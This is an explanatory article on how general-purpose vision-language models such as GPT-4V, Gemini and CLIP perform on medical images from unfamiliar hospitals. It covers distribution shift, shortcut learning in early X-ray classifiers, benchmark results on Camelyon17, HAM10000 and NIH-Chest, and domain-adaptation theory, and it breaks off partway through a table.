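# Testing General-Purpose AI Models on Medical Images from Unfamiliar Hospitals, and Building Medical Models from Them

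## Why general-purpose models are tested on images from unfamiliar hospitals

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and either answers in text or scores how well an image and a text match. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are general-purpose vision-language models, so a user can upload a chest X-ray and ask what it shows. Since 2023, researchers have tested such models on X-rays, skin photographs and tissue slides from hospitals, scanners or patients that probably differ from those in the models' training data. They want to know whether a clinic could trust the answers and whether developers could build medical tools on the models.

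### Matching models and chat models

Some vision-language models only score how well an image and a text match. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known of these, OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP has two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the matching score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. OpenAI trained the networks together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step used N images and their N captions, and adjusted the networks to raise the scores of the N true pairs and lower those of the N² − N false ones.

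CLIP has no fixed list of categories. To sort pictures into cats and dogs, a user writes the captions "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the one that scores higher for each picture. Given scores s₁, …, s_K for K captions, the probability of caption k is exp(s_k/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ), where τ is a constant set during training. A user can apply the same procedure to X-rays with the captions "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia" and "a normal chest X-ray", but the results may not be accurate.

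A chat model such as GPT-4V, the 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images, takes a picture and a question and writes an answer, which may contain a diagnosis, reasons, a stated confidence or a refusal. CLIP scores every candidate, so a researcher can move the threshold for raising an alarm and trade missed cases against false alarms. A chat model, by contrast, often just names a diagnosis, and any confidence it states is itself generated text. Testers therefore also look at calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and abstention, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a human.

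CLIP and GPT-4V are foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then reuse for many tasks. The simplest way to reuse one is zero-shot, with no task-specific training and no worked examples in the prompt. In-context learning adds labelled examples to the prompt but doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers learned during training. Fine-tuning changes the parameters through further training on data from a narrower field. A medical foundation model is a foundation model that developers have trained, or trained further, on medical data so that they can build many clinical tools from it.

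### What changes from one hospital to the next

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. An ordinary test score predicts performance at a new hospital only if the joint distribution of images and labels there is the same as in the training data. In *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023) describe this assumption as frequently violated in practice. Researchers call each source of data within a dataset a domain, which in medical datasets is usually one hospital.

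Clinical data shift in four main ways. All four appeared in a single comparison of chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*).

- Scanners differ. Even inside Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, whose images sat in the archive with inverted colours, so that air looked white. On tissue slides the counterpart is the stain, whose shade varies between laboratories.
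- Patients differ. The average age was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff bring to inpatients too unstable to travel, while all the Indiana X-rays were of outpatients.
- Prevalence, the share of cases with the disease, differs. Pneumonia was the label on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.
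- Labelling practice differs. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist's report raised it as a possibility. The other two sources were stricter.

In practice, these differences occur together and are hard to separate. Zech and colleagues attributed the high pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai to sicker patients and looser labels, but could not say how much each contributed. Similarly, a drop in a model's score at a new hospital does not by itself show what caused it.

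### How earlier medical classifiers failed

Concern about unfamiliar hospitals predates chat models. It began with the image classifiers of the late 2010s, which were small networks that could detect only a fixed list of findings. Developers usually tested them on held-out patients from the same hospitals that had supplied the training images. Zech and colleagues also tested on patients from hospitals that had supplied no training data, which is called external validation.

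AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on images from Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on patients at the NIH. Training on both hospitals together seemed to help a lot, with an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two, but the AUC was 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

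Much of that 0.931 score had little to do with lungs. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that a rule could score 0.861 without using the images, just by ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have it than every NIH patient. A network can apply the same rule if it can tell the hospitals apart, and one that the team trained to do so correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the frame to mark left and right indicated the hospital, but so did most other regions of the image.

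To check whether the pneumonia networks exploited this, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, with half from each hospital and 5% having pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is the most convincing part of the study, because the team varied only the split of cases between hospitals. The Indiana figures are rough, since that dataset had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

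A cue like this, which predicts the label in the test data but has nothing to do with the disease, is called a shortcut. A worse example came from the COVID-19 pandemic. Several teams had built detectors using X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources separated the two groups perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and negative X-rays from the NIH. The detector lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain.

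They then edited the images to find out why. Swapping in the left-right marker typical of the COVID-19 source raised the predicted odds of infection and had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such data let a system "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

Better data collection helps up to a point. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a 2023 check of four COVID-19 X-ray collections. One well-known public set contained shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast, while three sets curated by medical professionals contained neither. But when DeGrave and colleagues trained detectors on infected and uninfected patients from the same Spanish region, the detectors still did badly elsewhere.

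They also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray beam had entered the body, at new hospitals as well as at the old ones. If either is correlated with infection in both places, a detector that uses it as a shortcut will pass external validation. So a bad score at an unfamiliar hospital is fairly conclusive evidence against a model, but a good score is weaker evidence in its favour.

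Both studies are old, and their small networks are a poor guide to what GPT or Gemini can do, but hospitals still differ. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) cite differences in scanners, patient populations and reporting habits as reasons why chest X-ray models perform worse across hospitals. They could recover traces of where an image had come from in the image embeddings they examined, though their study was small and had to use the dataset's folder structure as a stand-in for hospital identity. Developers of medical vision-language models rarely analyse or correct for differences between scanners and institutions, according to *Robust Pre-Training of Medical Vision-and-Language Models* (2026).

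### Reasons for testing general models

CLIP gave researchers reason to hope that broad training would solve the problem. Ordinary image classifiers are trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million labelled photographs, and make more mistakes on sketches, odd camera angles and other images that differ from it. One standard network made five times as many mistakes on seven such shifted test sets as on ImageNet itself. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%. They reasoned that a model cannot learn correlations that hold only in a dataset it was not trained on, though it can still exploit correlations common to its own training data and the test.

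Later work weakened this hope. Researchers suspected contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. For *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed the training images that most resembled the test images and retrained CLIP. Its overall performance stayed high, so near-duplicates were not the main explanation. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, an overlapping team (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs, filtering out drawings and paintings as far as their classifier could. This version did markedly worse on drawings and paintings, so a good part of CLIP's apparent robustness had come from seeing many sketches in training.

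A general-purpose model might do well on X-rays from a supposedly unfamiliar hospital because its training data included similar X-rays, or the same ones, from the internet. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4V's training data, so outside testers cannot be sure which hospitals are unfamiliar to it. The original evidence for CLIP also did not extend to medicine, since Radford and colleagues listed detecting tumours in lymph node tissue among the tasks on which zero-shot CLIP was weak.

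Another, more practical reason for testing is that labelled medical images are scarce, because labelling takes expert time. Zech and colleagues labelled 405 Mount Sinai reports by hand and used them to train software to label the rest, and that software produced the loose pneumonia labels. A new disease makes the shortage worse, as the 408 COVID-19 images in the American detector show. A model that worked zero-shot would need labelled cases only for checking.

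Hospitals also have few ways to fix a closed model, one whose parameters stay with its developer. The usual remedy for distribution shift is to fine-tune on local images. Han and colleagues considered this impractical for GPT-4V in 2023 because of its size, and used in-context learning instead. A hospital that can do little to change a model has good reason to test it on local images before using it.

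Patients and physicians already use general-purpose models, and this growing use makes testing urgent, according to *Directing Generalist Vision-Language Models to Interpret Medical Images Across Populations* (2024). In that study, GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision were both worse at detecting abnormalities on darker skin and in older patients' X-rays.

The first medical trials of GPT-4V were discouraging. *Can GPT-4V(ision) Serve Medical Applications?* (2023) concluded that the model was still far from being able to support clinical decisions. In *Evaluating General Vision-Language Models for Clinical Medicine*, Jiang, Omiye and colleagues (2024) tested it on thousands of images. It chose the right category for 20% of endoscopy pictures, compared with 82% for a specialised network, and the right diagnosis for 6% of skin photographs. When allowed three guesses per skin photograph, it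 was right for 17% of images of the lightest skin, 29% of the middle group and 16% of the darkest, so accuracy did not fall steadily as skin got darker.

Low scores like these could mean that the model struggled because the images were unfamiliar, or that it would have failed on images from any hospital. To tell which, researchers need to compare results across data sources, which Han and colleagues were the first to attempt with GPT-4V.

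Researchers test general-purpose models on images from unfamiliar hospitals to find out whether the models are reliable in a clinic without further training, and whether they are a sound base for a medical foundation model. The answers can differ. A model that does no better than chance on tissue slides is useless to a pathologist today, but fine-tuning might make it accurate. A model that does well on images from unfamiliar hospitals could also do worse on them after medical training. Something similar happened when Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier on top of CLIP to ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points, but average accuracy fell slightly on test sets with a different distribution of images.

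## Tests of GPT-4V and later models on public datasets from several hospitals

In December 2023, Han and colleagues published a test of how often GPT-4V chose the right label zero-shot on 13 public datasets whose images come from several sources. Seven of the datasets show everyday or outdoor scenes, such as household objects, wildlife and satellite photographs. Four are medical, and two contain diagrams of molecules. For comparison, they tested CLIP and LLaVA, a chat model whose parameters anyone can download, on the same images.

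Each query to a chat model contained one image, the question "What is in this image?" and the list of possible labels. The model had to pick a label, state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1 and give its reasoning. OpenAI allowed 100 requests a day per account at first, and 500 from 2 December, so the team first drew about 180 random images from each dataset and later drew about 1,800. They also collected up to 180 images per dataset that CLIP had misclassified.

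### The four medical datasets

Camelyon17 consists of about 450,000 square patches cut from 50 slides of lymph nodes, which pathologists had examined for breast cancer that had spread. Five Dutch hospitals supplied ten slides each. The task is to classify each patch as tumour or normal. A patch is 96 pixels wide and counts as tumour if at least one pixel in its central 32-by-32 square is tumour tissue, as *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025) explains. All five hospitals used the same pair of dyes, but differences in their procedures changed the colours slightly. Three hospitals used the same type of scanner, while the other two each had their own, according to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026).

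The other three medical datasets are less clean as tests of unfamiliar hospitals.

- HAM10000 has about 10,000 dermatoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions. There are seven diagnoses, including melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and ordinary moles, and Han and colleagues divided the images into four domains.
- NIH-Chest has over 112,000 frontal chest X-rays from more than 30,000 patients. It has 15 classes: 14 findings, such as pneumonia and lung nodules, and one for no finding. Han and colleagues list two hospitals as its domains, although the NIH collected the images at its own Clinical Center. An X-ray can also show several findings at once, while the prompt allowed only one answer.
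- COVID has three classes (normal, ordinary pneumonia and COVID-19 pneumonia) and two domains, with images from various hospitals.

### Scores beside chance

A model that picks labels at random from K options is right 1/K of the time on average. The table compares the scores on the 1,800-image samples with that figure. It includes Office-Home, a set of photographs and drawings of household and office objects, as an example of everyday images.

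| Dataset | Classes | Chance | CLIP | LLaVA | GPT-4V | Images GPT-4V answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 65 | 0.015 | 0.778 | 0.703 | 0.889 | 1,800 |
| Camelyon17 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 1,799 |
| HAM10000 | 7 | 0.143 | 0.226 | 0.160 | 0.341 | 1,606 |
| NIH-Chest | 15 | 0.067 | 0.076 | 0.089 | 0.084 | 535 |
| COVID | 3 | 0.333 | 0.490 | 0.420 | 0.313 | 1,216 |

GPT-4V chose the right object from 65 options almost nine times in ten, but it could not tell tumour from normal tissue. On Camelyon17 it classified 923 of 1,799 patches correctly, an accuracy of 0.513. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion p from n cases, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), runs from 0.490 to 0.536 and so includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the patches as independent, but they come from only 50 slides, which differ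 greatly. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of pathology models, divided Camelyon17 into parts without splitting any slide between them, and the share of tumour patches in a part ranged from 0.1% to 83%.

The same formula gives intervals of 0.061 to 0.108 for NIH-Chest and 0.287 to 0.339 for COVID, both of which include chance. The interval for HAM10000 is 0.318 to 0.364, far above chance (0.143), so GPT-4V did extract useful information from the skin images, though it still got about two-thirds of them wrong.

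GPT-4V also did poorly on two non-medical datasets, scoring 0.238 on satellite images with 62 types of land use and 0.265 on wildlife photographs with 323 labels. Those scores are still many times higher than chance, but on three of the four medical sets GPT-4V did only about as well as random guessing.

These results are weak evidence of how the models perform on images from unfamiliar hospitals. For six of the everyday datasets, Han and colleagues broke accuracy down by domain, which shows whether a model does worse on sketches than on photographs, for example. For the medical datasets, they gave only totals across all hospitals. A breakdown would probably have shown little anyway, because the scores were close to chance, and a model that is guessing at one hospital can't do much worse at another. Han and colleagues took the medical scores as a sign that the models' training data may have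 lacked images like these, but outsiders cannot check this for GPT-4V.

### Missing answers

GPT-4V returned no usable answer for 1,265 of the 1,800 NIH-Chest images and 584 of the 1,800 COVID images. Han and colleagues excluded these images from the accuracy calculations and listed failed queries among the study's limitations. CLIP and LLaVA answered every query, so they were scored on all the NIH-Chest X-rays, while GPT-4V was scored on only 30% of them.

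If a model answers *a* of *n* queries and gets *c* right, its accuracy over all *n* lies between *c*/*n*, if every missing answer counts as wrong, and (*c* + *n* − *a*)/*n*, if every missing answer counts as right.

| Dataset | Reported | Missing counted as wrong | Missing counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| HAM10000 | 0.341 | 0.304 | 0.412 |
| COVID | 0.313 | 0.211 | 0.536 |
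| NIH-Chest | 0.084 | 0.025 | 0.728 |

The true figure for NIH-Chest is very unlikely to be near 0.728, but the range is too wide to rank GPT-4V against CLIP or LLaVA on chest X-rays from the reported 0.084. On COVID, GPT-4V comes last among the three models if the missing answers count as wrong and first if they count as right. The conclusions for Camelyon17 and HAM10000 are the same either way.

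Han and colleagues suggested that queries went unanswered either because the service failed (usage limits, faults at OpenAI, network trouble) or because the image was too unusual for the model to respond properly. Service failures should affect all datasets about equally, but GPT-4V answered all 1,800 Office-Home queries and all but one of the Camelyon17 queries. It seems more likely that the model, or a safety filter around it, often declined to interpret chest X-rays. The evidence is mixed, though, because 41 of 180 Camelyon17 queries in the smaller sample also went unanswered, and those images were of the same kind as the 1,799 that later got answers.

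A clinic would want a model to abstain from cases it cannot judge, but abstention helps only if the model is more accurate on the cases it does answer. On NIH-Chest and COVID, the model's accuracy on those cases was no better than chance, so even if the missing answers were refusals, they did not leave a set of cases it could handle.

### Images that CLIP got wrong

On Camelyon17 images that CLIP had misclassified, GPT-4V got 157 out of 157 right, and LLaVA got 5 out of 180. Han and colleagues interpret GPT-4V's lead on such images across the datasets as a sign of robustness, meaning that it could still classify difficult images where CLIP had failed.

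That reading is probably wrong for Camelyon17, because the test measures how often GPT-4V disagrees with CLIP. There are only two labels and CLIP mislabeled all of these images, so the right answer is always the one CLIP didn't choose. A program that reversed CLIP's answers would score 100% on these images without examining them, but about 50% on a random sample.

The counts from the random sample fit this explanation. CLIP was wrong on 906 of the 1,800 random patches. If GPT-4V was right on all of those, as it was on the 157, then only 17 of its 923 correct answers came from the 894 patches that CLIP got right, and the two models would have disagreed on about 99% of patches. If both models were basing their answers on the tissue, even badly, they would agree far more often. The simplest explanation is that one of them answered "tumour" nearly every time and the other "normal". This is an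 inference from the published totals, but a separate experiment supports it. In *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images* (2024), GPT-4V labelled as tumour every tumour patch in PatchCamelyon, a similar set of lymph node images, and also 80% of the normal ones.

The two molecular datasets, which also have two labels each, show the same pattern. In both, GPT-4V scored 100 out of 100 on the cases CLIP got wrong, but 0.488 and 0.514 on random samples.

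The test is more informative when there are more labels. On Office-Home, ruling out CLIP's wrong answer leaves 64 options, so a guess would be right less than 2% of the time. GPT-4V correctly labelled 77% of the images CLIP got wrong, which is good evidence that it recognises household objects that CLIP does not. On COVID, only two options remain, and GPT-4V got 38 of 70 right, about what random guessing would give. On HAM10000, it scored 0.308 on the images CLIP got wrong, slightly below its 0.341 on random images.

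Han and colleagues also tested robustness by adding random noise to three datasets of everyday images and by using an image generator called ControlNet to produce new versions in other styles. GPT-4V's accuracy on Office-Home fell from 0.889 to 0.874 with noise and was 0.755 on the generated images. They chose these datasets because GPT-4V already did well on them, so the test did not cover noisy or unusually stained medical images.

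They judged GPT-4V's stated confidence and reasoning from a few individual examples, which are not enough to show whether the confidence figures were well calibrated. On everyday objects, GPT-4V was often certain and gave detailed reasons. On a skin lesion, it was less confident and recommended further clinical tests, which they considered prudent.

Han and colleagues concluded that GPT-4V needs fine-tuning on specialist data before use in fields like medicine, and hoped that their analysis might inspire work on medical foundation models. Whether a general model would be a good base for a medical one depends on why it fails zero-shot, and their scores don't show why. The model may not encode the relevant details of the image, or it may encode them without linking them to the right diagnosis.

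### What trained classifiers achieve on the same slides

An ordinary image classifier can learn to classify the patches, so the scores near 0.5 can't be explained by the patches being too small or too blurry. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports results for such a classifier, trained from scratch with the standard recipe from WILDS, a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift that includes Camelyon17. WILDS assigns three of the five hospitals to training and holds out the other two. The classifier was trained on 302,436 patches from the three training hospitals and was right on 96.6% of other patches from those hospitals. On the two held-out hospitals its accuracy was 78.7% and 67.3%.

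Even the classifier's worst result was well above any result from GPT-4V, CLIP or LLaVA on Camelyon17 in 2023. More careful training narrows the gap, and in work described below, Zhang, Li and colleagues list 94.8% as the best earlier result on Camelyon17.

When a model's accuracy falls from 97% to 67% on images from an unfamiliar hospital, local data or better stain correction might fix the problem. GPT-4V's failure was different because it showed no sign of being able to do the task at any hospital.

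### Why general models failed: the "mapping deficiency" diagnosis

Zhang, Li and colleagues ran similar tests on 14 models and 20 datasets in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), and tried to find the cause of the failures. An updated version with 15 models, *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, was presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. The table gives the updated version's zero-shot scores for three commercial models. XCOVFour contains chest X-rays and CT-XCOV contains CT scans, both collected for detecting COVID-19.

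| Dataset | Chance | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 | Claude 3 | Best earlier trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 0.500 | 0.472 | 0.485 | 0.452 | 0.948 |
| HAM10000 | 0.143 | 0.487 | 0.571 | 0.288 | 0.965 |
| NIH-Chest | 0.050 | 0.098 | 0.134 | 0.075 | 0.294 |
| XCOVFour | 0.250 | 0.190 | 0.390 | 0.303 | 0.955 |
| CT-XCOV | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.503 | 0.515 | 0.930 |

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the models' predictions were near-random on the CT scans and on Camelyon17, where the best of the 15 models reached 0.588. But Gemini 1.5 scored four times the chance rate on HAM10000, so the paper's statement that all the models made near-random predictions on all the medical datasets is too broad. A low score on NIH-Chest is weaker evidence against a model than a low score on Camelyon17, because even the best trained models do poorly on NIH-Chest.

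The researchers considered three possible causes. The first was that the models misunderstood the prompt's wording. To test this, the researchers wrote longer prompts that described the medical field, the expertise required and the typical appearance of each class. These hardly helped on average, but individual models' scores changed a lot, some rising and others falling. On HAM10000, LLaVA rose from 0.363 to 0.621 while GPT-4V fell from 0.530 to 0.291. The 2025 version adds a comprehension test, in which GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, wrote questions about the prompts and marked other models' answers out of ten. Gemini 1.5 averaged 9.3 on the basic Camelyon17 prompt, compared with 1.3 when the researchers shuffled its answers. The models evidently understood the task, although LLaVA's improvement suggests that wording still mattered for some of them.

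The second possible cause was that the models' image networks failed to capture the relevant visual details. The team tested this with linear probing, which freezes an image network and trains a simple classifier on its embeddings. In CLIP, for example, suppose z is the embedding of a patch, and t₁ and t₂ are the embeddings of the captions for tumour and normal tissue, all scaled to the same length. Zero-shot CLIP answers "tumour" when z · (t₁ − t₂) > 0. A linear probe answers "tumour" when w · z + b > 0, where training on labelled images sets the weights w and the constant b. Both rules draw a flat boundary through the same embeddings and differ only in how that boundary is set. If the probe works and the captions do not, z contains the relevant information, but the captions put the boundary in the wrong place.

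Zhang and colleagues found that using a probe raised CLIP's accuracy from 0.219 to 0.840 on HAM10000, from 0.500 to 0.830 on the CT scans and from 0.050 to 0.740 on NIH-Chest. They concluded that the main obstacle was the third possible cause, which they called mapping deficiency, in which the models encode both the meanings of the words and the visual details but were trained on too few medical images to match them.

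The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than these jumps suggest. The probe scored 0.740 on NIH-Chest, while the best result that the same team lists for any trained model on that dataset is 0.294. On a satellite dataset, the probe scored 1.000, while the best earlier result was 0.380. A simple classifier on CLIP's embeddings is very unlikely to beat specialised systems by this much, so the probes were probably tested on an easier version of the task, perhaps with fewer classes. The probing results also omit Camelyon17, the dataset on which the general models failed most completely. A probe trained on labelled images can also learn shortcuts, such as the differences between sources that early COVID-19 detectors relied on.

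Another problem is that outsiders cannot probe GPT-4V or Gemini, because their image networks are closed. In 2024 the team argued that most modern chat models extract visual features better than CLIP, so CLIP's success implied that they would succeed too. In the 2025 version, the team also probed the image networks of open chat models and got results comparable to CLIP's.

Later studies support this explanation with cleaner comparisons. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on the embeddings of general-purpose image-text matching models such as CLIP. On CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays from Stanford, average AUC rose from 0.504 to 0.845. This shows that the embeddings contain information useful for classifying the X-rays, but not that the probes would work at a new hospital, because the training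 and test images were not split by hospital.

If models lack the link between words and visual details, training on medical captions should also help. A July 2026 test in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* suggests that it does, at least sometimes. CLIP was right on 43% of Camelyon17 patches when it had to answer every one. BiomedCLIP, a similar model trained on 15 million figures and captions from medical papers, was right on 62%. PubMedCLIP, whose medical training consisted of radiology images, was right on 50%. BiomedCLIP did better than guessing but still worse than the ordinary trained classifier did at its worst hospital.

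### Scores for newer models

Researchers have rerun parts of these tests on newer general models, and some of the results conflict. For Camelyon17, the main conflicting results come from Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*. They used almost the same prompt as Han and colleagues, without the request for reasoning, and reported zero-shot accuracies of 77% for GPT-4o and 71% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The test had only 100 patches, but the confidence intervals, roughly 69% to 85% and 62% to 80%, clearly exclude chance. Zhang and colleagues measured 48.5% for Gemini 1.5 on the same dataset.

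The two teams may have used different versions of Gemini 1.5, and patches from different slides. Another possible reason is that this many-shot study often put many test images into one request. Its experiments on other datasets showed that seeing a batch of similar images, even without labels, can make a model more accurate because it learns how the images vary. A model that calls every patch a tumour when shown one at a time might do better if it could compare them. Nobody has confirmed this for Camelyon17, but if it is right, GPT-4V's 2023 score reflected the test's one-image format as well as the model's abilities.

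Results on PatchCamelyon were less encouraging. *In-Context Learning for Label-Efficient Cancer Image Classification in Oncology* (2025) reports zero-shot F1 scores of 0.51 to 0.61 for detecting tumours, across several models including GPT-4o. F1 combines the share of tumours that a model finds with the share of its tumour predictions that are correct. If half the patches contain tumour, a model that always answers "tumour" has an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than any of these scores.

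*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (November 2026), the most recent study on tissue, uses a different dataset, which covers nine types of tissue from bowel cancer slides. Google's open general model Gemma 3 classified 35.5% of 10,004 patches correctly, where chance is 11%. MedGemma, a version that Google trained further on medical data, reached 40.6% but almost never recognised three of the nine tissue types. A small trained classifier scored 99.7%, but the researchers consider this figure inflated because information from the test patches leaked into the classifier's training.

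Researchers have retested models most often on HAM10000, where scores differ as much between studies as between models. GPT-4V scored 0.341 in Han and colleagues' study and 0.530 in Zhang and colleagues' 2024 paper. Gemini 1.5 scored 0.333 in the many-shot study and 0.571 in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 version. The mix of diagnoses in each sample probably explains part of this. About two thirds of HAM10000 images show ordinary moles, so a model that labels every image a mole would score about 0.67 on a random sample and 0.143 on a sample with equal numbers of each diagnosis. The many-shot study used equal numbers, and Han and colleagues sampled from every class. A HAM10000 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sample's class balance.

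Comparing models within one study avoids this problem. In *DermAgent*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran several models on the same set of 642 HAM10000 images, which included extra images of the rarer diagnoses. GPT-4o was right on 48.9%, and OpenAI's newer and generally stronger GPT-5.2 on only 36.0%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 51.1%, about the same as the best medical chat model at 52.7%. The team's own system, in which GPT-4o uses specialised skin classifiers and a library of over 400,000 diagnosed cases, scored highest at 61.8%. On a harder test with 134 skin diseases, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 both scored about 15%.

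Results on chest X-rays were different. The recent test most similar to NIH-Chest required models to locate findings, which is harder than choosing them from a list. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) laid a grid over each X-ray and asked for the coordinates of nine kinds of abnormality. GPT-5 was right 49.7% of the time and GPT-4 39.1%, so the newer model was clearly better here. A network trained for the task scored 59.9% and radiologists 80.1%. MedGemma scored 17.7%, far below both general models.

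GPT-5.2 is the newest commercial model in any of these tests, and OpenAI has since replaced it. The scores on Camelyon17 and NIH-Chest come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Those scores show that general models of that period could not read these images reliably without help, but they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

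## What a score on shifted images can establish in theory

A distribution shift is a difference between two distributions. Camelyon17 is shifted for a particular model if its joint distribution of images x and labels y, P(x, y), differs from that of the model's training data, so the same slides can be shifted for one model and not for another. Different scanners and patients change P(x), different prevalence changes P(y), and different labelling practice changes P(y | x). Researchers who train a classifier on three of the Camelyon17 hospitals have both the training and test data, so they know that the other two hospitals are new to it, but researchers who test GPT-4V or Gemini have only the test data.

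### Inferring a shift from a low score

Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, compared zero-shot accuracy with random guessing and took a small difference as a sign of a large shift. They reasoned that a model whose training data barely covered a kind of image should do only slightly better than chance on it. They applied this proxy to four models on public datasets, and chose Camelyon17, HAM10000, NIH-Chest and COVID as their examples of large shifts.

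The trouble is that unfamiliar images are only one possible cause of a near-chance score.

- The label names may be uninformative. Han and colleagues asked GPT-4V whether pictured molecules were "active" or "inactive". It replied that a chemical structure has no such state "in the context of physical motion or activity", so it had not understood what the labels meant.
- The image may be too small. Trained classifiers cope with Camelyon17's small patches, but a general model built for larger pictures may not.
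- The prompt may leave out the labelling rule. The question "What is in this image?" does not tell the model that only the central square of a Camelyon17 patch counts. If there is tumour only near the edge, the official label is "normal", and a model that correctly spots the tumour loses a point.
- The model may refuse, or the query may fail, as happened with most of the NIH-Chest images.

The proxy also has no threshold for calling a dataset unfamiliar. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini's zero-shot accuracy on Camelyon17 was 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But it was 32.6% on HAM10000, where chance is 14.3%, and 52.8% on COVID, where chance is 33.3%. The ranking of datasets also depends on whether distance from chance is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the earlier GPT-4V test, the model scored about 20 percentage points above chance on the skin images in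 HAM10000 and 22 points above it on satellite images, which makes the two look about equally unfamiliar. As a ratio, it scored 2.4 times chance on the skin images and 15 times chance on the satellite images.

Fine-tuning results are another reason to doubt the proxy. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image network on some domains of each dataset and tested it on the others. Accuracy was 32.4 points higher than zero-shot on Camelyon17 but 1.5 points lower on NIH-Chest. The proxy puts both datasets in the same category, yet only one task was easy to learn from examples. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) describes the Camelyon17 images as completely different from its models' pre-training data, yet all of the models exceeded 90% accuracy on the shifted test after training on the task, which the study calls relatively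 easy. These models were not zero-shot, so the result doesn't directly refute the proxy, but it does show that images can be very unlike a model's original training data without being hard to classify.

Han and colleagues also reasoned in reverse, from a high score to familiar images. GPT-4V, CLIP and LLaVA all scored above 95% on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories, and the team suggested that the models' training data may have included it. All three models still scored above 95% after the team added random noise to the images, and they suggested that the noisy set might have been in the training data too. It can't have been, because they had just made the noisy images. A likelier explanation is that the categories, such as dog and guitar, are easy to tell apart even with noise.

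### The domain-adaptation bound

Learning theory offers something firmer than a proxy. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error a classifier can make in a new domain. Their result covers yes-or-no questions. Let h be a classifier from some class H, such as all the rules that a certain kind of network can express. Let S be the source domain, where the training data came from, and T the target domain, here a new hospital. Then

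ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

| Term | Meaning | What a tester needs to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| ε_T(h) | Error rate of h at the new hospital | Labelled images from the new hospital |
| ε_S(h) | Error rate of h in the source domain | Labelled images from the source |
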